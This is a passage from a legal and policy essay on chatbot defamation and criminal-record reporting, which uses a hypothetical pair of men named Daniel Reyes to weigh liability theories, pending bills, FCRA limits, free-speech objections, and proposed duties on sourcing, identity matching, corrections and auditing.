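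Volokh accepts that the filter would block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded accusations. He thinks reasonable steps are enough, and that a company that says filtering is impossible should have to prove it. He compares an AI company to a bookstore, which can be liable for selling a libelous book once it knows what the book contains. He would make an exception for genuine disputes, such as when a chatbot accurately repeats a credible source and the person described says the source is wrong.

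This is a sensible rule for invented crimes like the murders ChatGPT attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It helps the first Daniel Reyes less, because he cannot report an answer he has never seen. His complaint about the burglary is also harder to handle, because the conviction is real but belongs to his namesake.

### Liability for careless design

Volokh's other theory, negligent design, does not depend on a complaint. A plaintiff would point to a "reasonable alternative design", a product liability term for a practical change that would have made the product safer. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh describes asking GPT-4 which American law professors had criminal convictions. The model named a real professor and described plagiarism allegations, then withdrew them when he asked for details. As an alternative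 design, he suggests that a program could recheck its own answer whenever the answer seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel or reputation. By 2026, *Apertus 1.5* reported pre-release tests for defamation of private people, so a plaintiff can now point to a developer that considered the risk.

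Scholars disagree about how much existing law can do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law already makes an AI company liable if a defective design causes it to publish a libel. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) found "many roadblocks" to holding anyone liable, partly because liability depends on technical details of how a system works. Settling those details through lawsuits is also expensive, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* acknowledges that allowing such claims would bring many more of them, "sound or not". A statute that listed specific precautions would give companies and juries a clearer standard.

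### A general duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a much broader duty. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or bias that gradually damage public knowledge. They found that European law mostly limits duties of truthfulness to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. Their duty would require every provider of language models to align its models with the facts, draw on a wide range of sources and report on how it does so.

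A promising precedent is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection to either. The court held that Google did not have to screen its suggestions in advance. But once someone reported a violation, Google had to prevent similar ones in the future, which is a broader duty than removing the reported phrase.

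The broad duty fits criminal records poorly. Wachter and colleagues designed it for harms too gradual for libel law, whereas a false burglary conviction can make someone lose an apartment in a day. Drawing on more sources would not help Reyes either, because the chatbot's mistake comes from combining accurate stories about two men.

### Duties that depend on use

The FCRA lets companies supply reports only for certain purposes, such as hiring and renting. In a brief defending the statute, the Justice Department traced this limit to Congress's concern about confidentiality. A new law could also base duties on purpose, without treating every chatbot provider as a consumer reporting agency. Certain duties would apply when a company sells an AI product for hiring or renting, or when a user of a general chatbot states that purpose. The provider would not have to question a neighbor who looks someone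 up out of curiosity. But a landlord who types only a name would not trigger the duties, so some basic protections need to apply to everyone.

### Warnings and existing law

Lidsky and Daves argue in *Inevitable Errors* that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for mistakes that language models cannot avoid. AI companies would have to warn users about these mistakes and keep search records for a limited time, so that plaintiffs could prove what readers saw. In return, courts would treat the companies as distributors of information. The law would treat users who carelessly spread a false accusation like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists.

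The search records would help Reyes prove what the landlord read. The rest of the proposal would help him less, since a landlord who silently rejects an applicant has not repeated the accusation to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises AI companies not to rely on disclaimers alone and suggests human review for sensitive topics such as crime.

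### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Several recent American bills would make chatbot companies liable for harm to users. In this case the user is the landlord, so Reyes would need a law that also protects the people a chatbot describes.

New Jersey's A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would make providers responsible for injury "to a user" even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). EPIC, which helped write the model for the bill, listed "reputational injuries" among the harms chatbots cause, but the phrase "to a user" could still exclude Reyes.

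The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, fits his case better. It would let anyone sue over harm from an AI system, including "financial or reputational injury", and would stop companies from using their terms to limit liability unreasonably. In a lawsuit over a system's design, the plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. But the bill's findings state that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", so an AI company could argue that it does not cover what a chatbot writes. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

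| Proposal | Harm it covers | Would it help Reyes? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Harm to any person, including to reputation | Probably, unless a court excludes speech |
| New Jersey A5607 | Injury to a user | Doubtful |
| Illinois SB3368 | Bodily harm from wrong information, to users or others | No |
| New York S5668 | Wrong or harmful information given to a user | Unclear |
| Blackburn discussion draft (federal) | Foreseeable harm to users | Doubtful |

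The Illinois General Assembly bill would also stop companies from escaping liability just by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. New York's bill went to a Senate committee in January 2026, and PRIA's bill tracker page, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, lists no later action. Senator Blackburn's draft would end Section 230, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most state chatbot bills rely on enforcement by attorneys general, while a few make companies liable for specific harms to minors and bar them from disclaiming that liability.

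In March 2026, by contrast, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, Tran reports in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). That advice would not clearly protect a developer from Reyes, because the model wrote the false sentence and the landlord may not have broken any law.

### A source for every accusation

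One basic duty would require a chatbot to have a source before it links a named person to a crime. Software would check each sentence about an arrest, charge or conviction against the page it cites, and remove the sentence if the page did not support it. This would stop most invented crimes. It could also catch sentences that give someone the wrong role in a crime, if the software checked whom the page describes as the offender.

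Checking accusations should cost little because most answers contain none. If one answer in 500 contains an accusation and each check costs two cents, the total would be $40 per million answers.

Developers could object that models can state many true facts without consulting a source. But a search should quickly find a source for a well-known conviction, and a chatbot without search can decline to accuse a private person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers another objection, that AI answers are valuable as a tentative start to research. A journalist may well treat an unsupported accusation as a lead to check, but a landlord with ten applicants can choose someone else without checking it.

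In Reyes's case, this duty would still allow a bad answer: "Police arrested Daniel Reyes for theft in 2016, and he has a burglary conviction from 2019." Each claim would have a supporting link, but the two claims are about different men.

### No match on a name alone

To prevent that answer, the chatbot would have to match more than a name before attributing a record to the person the user asked about. Columbia Journalism Review describes a lawsuit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist, who says that Microsoft's Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a man with a conviction. Requiring another matching detail, such as a hometown or profession, and no conflicting ones would probably have distinguished the two men. Common names would require more matching details. The two men named Daniel Reyes were born in the same year, so adding a birth year would not be enough.

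The chatbot would tell the landlord, "Public reports mention more than one Daniel Reyes, and a name alone does not show whether any of them is your applicant." It should not mention the burglary, even with a label like the one in *Erickson*, because an unmatched record that the landlord cannot check would cause worry and be of little use.

The chatbot can comply with the duty by declining to make the match, so the company doesn't have to collect more personal data, which privacy advocates could oppose. Asking for Reyes's full birth date, old addresses and part of his Social Security number might help the chatbot tell the two men apart, but it would also give a general AI company sensitive details about someone who may not know that the conversation took place. A full birth date often wouldn't help anyway, since news stories usually give only an age and a town. Identity data belongs in screening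 products because they can compare it with court files and the FCRA gives applicants a right to dispute mistakes.

Over-refusal is a more serious problem. The second man's landlord might not learn about a real conviction, and frustrated users might turn to a less careful chatbot. In the earlier example of a million people, the chatbot correctly reported 80,000 convictions and falsely reported 9,000. Suppose the name rule removed 90% of the false reports and a quarter of the true ones. It would then report 60,000 real convictions and 900 false ones, so the share of reports that were false would fall from about 10% to 1.5%. The chatbot would lose about two and a half correct reports for each false one it prevented.

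That trade-off is reasonable in hiring and housing. A landlord who gets no answer can order a proper report cheaply, while an applicant who loses an apartment because of a false answer may never find out why. It is worse for reporters and historians, but they can usually supply more details about the person they are researching.

A company could also comply by refusing every question about crime. Regulators should therefore count refusals as well as false accusations, especially when the user has supplied enough information to identify the right person.

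### Outcomes and dates

A third duty would require any mention of an arrest, charge or eviction filing to include its date and outcome. If the chatbot could not find the outcome, it would have to make that clear and not describe an old case as pending. This would require an extra search.

An AI system that followed this duty and had only the 2016 story would write, "Police arrested a man named Daniel Reyes for theft in March 2016. I found no report of the outcome, and an arrest is not a conviction." This summary would still harm Reyes, but more searching would not normally find the dismissal, because it is sealed.

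It would be better to let general chatbots report recent arrests as unresolved, with the date, and to set stricter limits on old cases in hiring and housing, than to ban any mention of an arrest without an outcome. TransUnion's rental screening business accepted a similar limit on eviction filings, but for general chatbots such a ban would go too far, since it would suppress news of last week's arrest of a suspected murderer.

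### Old and sealed records in hiring and housing

When a user is choosing a tenant or an employee, an AI system should withhold the records that a screening company would have to leave out. The system would not tell the landlord about the first man's theft case, which was too old to report after March 2023. It could still report the second man's burglary conviction if it had enough information to identify him.

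A chatbot can apply the seven-year limit by reading the date of a story, but it usually cannot tell whether a court has sealed a case. A rule based only on dates would have allowed the chatbot to report the theft charge between the sealing in 2021 and March 2023. A professional screening product could avoid this error by checking the current court docket, where the sealed case would no longer appear. A general chatbot without access to the docket could leave out old arrests that it cannot verify.

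The answer should also be worded the same as it would be for someone with no reportable record. If the landlord read "One record was withheld," they would learn almost as much as from the record itself.

Landlords could avoid this duty by not telling the AI system about the apartment, but the duty would always cover companies that sell AI screening, because they cannot plausibly deny knowing what their customers want.

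### Is there a right to publish true court records?

The strongest objection to withholding records is that the First Amendment protects true statements. General Information Services (GIS), a screening company, made this argument against the FCRA's seven-year limit. In early 2010, Shamara King applied for a job with the US Postal Service, which bought a report on her from GIS. The report listed ten charges from July 2000 that prosecutors had dropped. King sued, and GIS argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop it from reporting truthful information from public records.

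In *King v. General Information Services, Inc*, the federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected that defense (Tucker, 2012). She reasoned that GIS sold its reports only to paying customers for business decisions, so they concerned private matters and had less protection than public debate. She then applied the usual test for commercial speech, which asks whether a restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. A reasonable fit between the restriction and that interest is enough.

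Protecting people from the disclosure of old, damaging information met that test. The FTC described the limit as part of a balance between privacy and the flow of information that screening companies need. GIS pointed out that the government could stop publishing criminal records instead. Tucker answered that closing the records to everyone would restrict even more speech.

GIS relied heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of data on doctors' prescriptions. The judge thought Vermont had tried to sway public debate against brand-name drugs, whereas Congress had regulated consumer reporting agencies because of their unusual influence over people's lives. It did not matter that employers could still get the same facts elsewhere, because a law can target a major source of harm without covering every source.

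The charges were already public, but the judge, quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and a computerized summary in one place. People have an interest in the "practical obscurity" of old records, meaning that the records are public but hard to find and combine.

That reasoning applies well to a chatbot that gathers scattered pages in seconds and gives the result to one landlord, but less well to a news story that anyone could find by searching for Reyes's name. *King* is also a single trial court's decision, and GIS had agreed that the commercial speech test was the right one, which an AI company would probably dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that AI output deserves as much protection as a newspaper, because readers benefit from it and companies design their programs to give reliable answers. The James Madison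 Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) goes further, calling choices about training data and guardrails "expressive speech decisions".

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects courts to apply the existing defamation exception to AI, so even on his view companies have no general right to publish false accusations. Duties to prevent false accusations therefore have a firmer legal basis than duties to withhold true records. *King* supports withholding such records in screening products, and perhaps when a chatbot user asks for help choosing a tenant. It does not support keeping everyone, including reporters and neighbors, from learning about a sealed or old case.

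The public's interest in officials' records is another reason to base the rule on the purpose of the request. If the first Daniel Reyes ran for sheriff, voters could reasonably ask about his theft arrest, and a chatbot should be free to report it with whatever it could find about the outcome. If he applied for an apartment during the campaign, the landlord would have no better reason to see the dismissed charge than before he ran. A rule that exempted public figures completely would treat both requests the same.

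Officials should still benefit from the accuracy duties. ChatGPT's false claim about Brian Hood hurt him and misled voters. But an official should not be able to use a complaint to remove a credible allegation. In a genuine dispute, the chatbot could name the source of the allegation and report the official's denial.

### Corrections that last

A correction duty would set a deadline for fixing a false claim and require the fix to apply in other products and later models too. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a framework for making AI applications accountable, reports that many of them lack a defined way to complain. The duty should require a result, such as the system no longer repeating the false claim, and let the company choose the method.

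A company could block an accusation that is plausibly false within a few days and finish checking it within 30 days, the FCRA's normal limit. It would then test each new model against its list of corrections before release. Its filter would also have to cover businesses that use the model through the company's servers, which OpenAI's block on Hood's name did not. If a business runs its own copy of an open model, the developer cannot install the filter. *Defamation by AI* (2026) would make developers more responsible once they are notified of a specific falsehood and would hold businesses that deploy models to negligence standards that vary with context. Under that division, a business running its own copy might have to apply the correction itself.

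People with real convictions would try to use the system to hide them. The company could ask for evidence, such as a dismissal order, and restore a blocked claim if the complaint turned out to be false. The list of corrections would also contain damaging claims about named people, so the company should apply it on its own servers and not send copies to customers.

If the first Daniel Reyes sent in his dismissal order, the chatbot could no longer present the theft charge as open or as a conviction. The company should handle the burglary differently, because blocking any mention of it would also suppress accurate information about the second man. It should record that at least two people share the name and require more identifying details before linking either man to a record. The chatbot would then tell anyone who asks that the name alone is not enough to identify which man they mean.

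Correcting the answer the landlord already received is harder. Under the FCRA, Reyes must name the people he wants notified. The search records that Lidsky and Daves propose would let a company notify everyone who had received the false accusation without names from him. But the company would have to search private conversations for his name, so it should do this only after confirming a serious error, and it should delete the records after a fixed period. New Jersey's bill would generally limit that period to two years.

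### Five versions of the Reyes question

If all these duties were in force, the answer would depend on who asked and what information they supplied. The table assumes that the two men's full birth dates differ.

| Who asks | What the system knows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord using a chatbot | A name and the purpose | "Public reports mention more than one Daniel Reyes. A name alone does not show whether any of them is your applicant." |
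| A screening product checking the first man | Full birth date, addresses and current court files | "No reportable criminal record found." |
| A screening product checking the second man | The same kinds of details | "Burglary conviction, 2019", with the court, the case number and the date of the check |
| A curious neighbor using a chatbot | Only a name | "News stories mention people with this name. Nothing found shows whether any of them is your neighbor." |
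| A voter, if the first man runs for sheriff | His name, age, town and campaign | "Police arrested him for theft in March 2016. No report of the outcome was found, and an arrest is not a conviction." |

If Reyes published the dismissal order, the chatbot would have to add the outcome to the voter's answer.

### Checking whether the duties work

An auditor could test compliance by comparing AI answers with official records:

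1. Recruit people who agree to a search of their court files, including many with no record and many with common names.
2. Read the files directly, since state repositories often lack outcomes, and write down the correct answer for each person as of a fixed date.
3. Ask each system about each person in several ways: by name only, with a town and age, and with a statement that the user is hiring or renting.
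4. Have two people grade the answers without knowing which company's system produced them. They should count false accusations, missed convictions, missing outcomes, records that the system should have withheld and unnecessary refusals.

The test should use real court files, but fictional ones are safer for sealed cases. An auditor who typed the details of a real sealed case into a chatbot would give the chatbot's company information that the court had sealed. Fictional stories and dockets in a private search index would avoid that.

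The auditor needs a large sample. Suppose the auditor asks about 300 people with no convictions, and the chatbot makes no false accusations. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 1%. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%, the rate in the example of a million people. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

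If the chatbot made three false accusations in 300 cases, the observed rate would be 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6% at the same confidence level. Asking about the same person ten times does not count as ten independent cases, because the chatbot is likely to repeat its mistake. A sample of 300 people also reveals little about the error rate for people with common names if it includes only five of them. The auditor should test a separate, larger group of people with common names and report that group's results on their own.

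A company should repeat the audit when it releases a new model or makes a major change to its search system. It should also have to keep errors within a fixed limit. The *Apertus 1.5* developers released the model despite its weaker defamation results in one language, partly because it still improved on other commonly used open models. If a legal duty relied only on such comparisons, every company could pass even if all their chatbots made too many false accusations.
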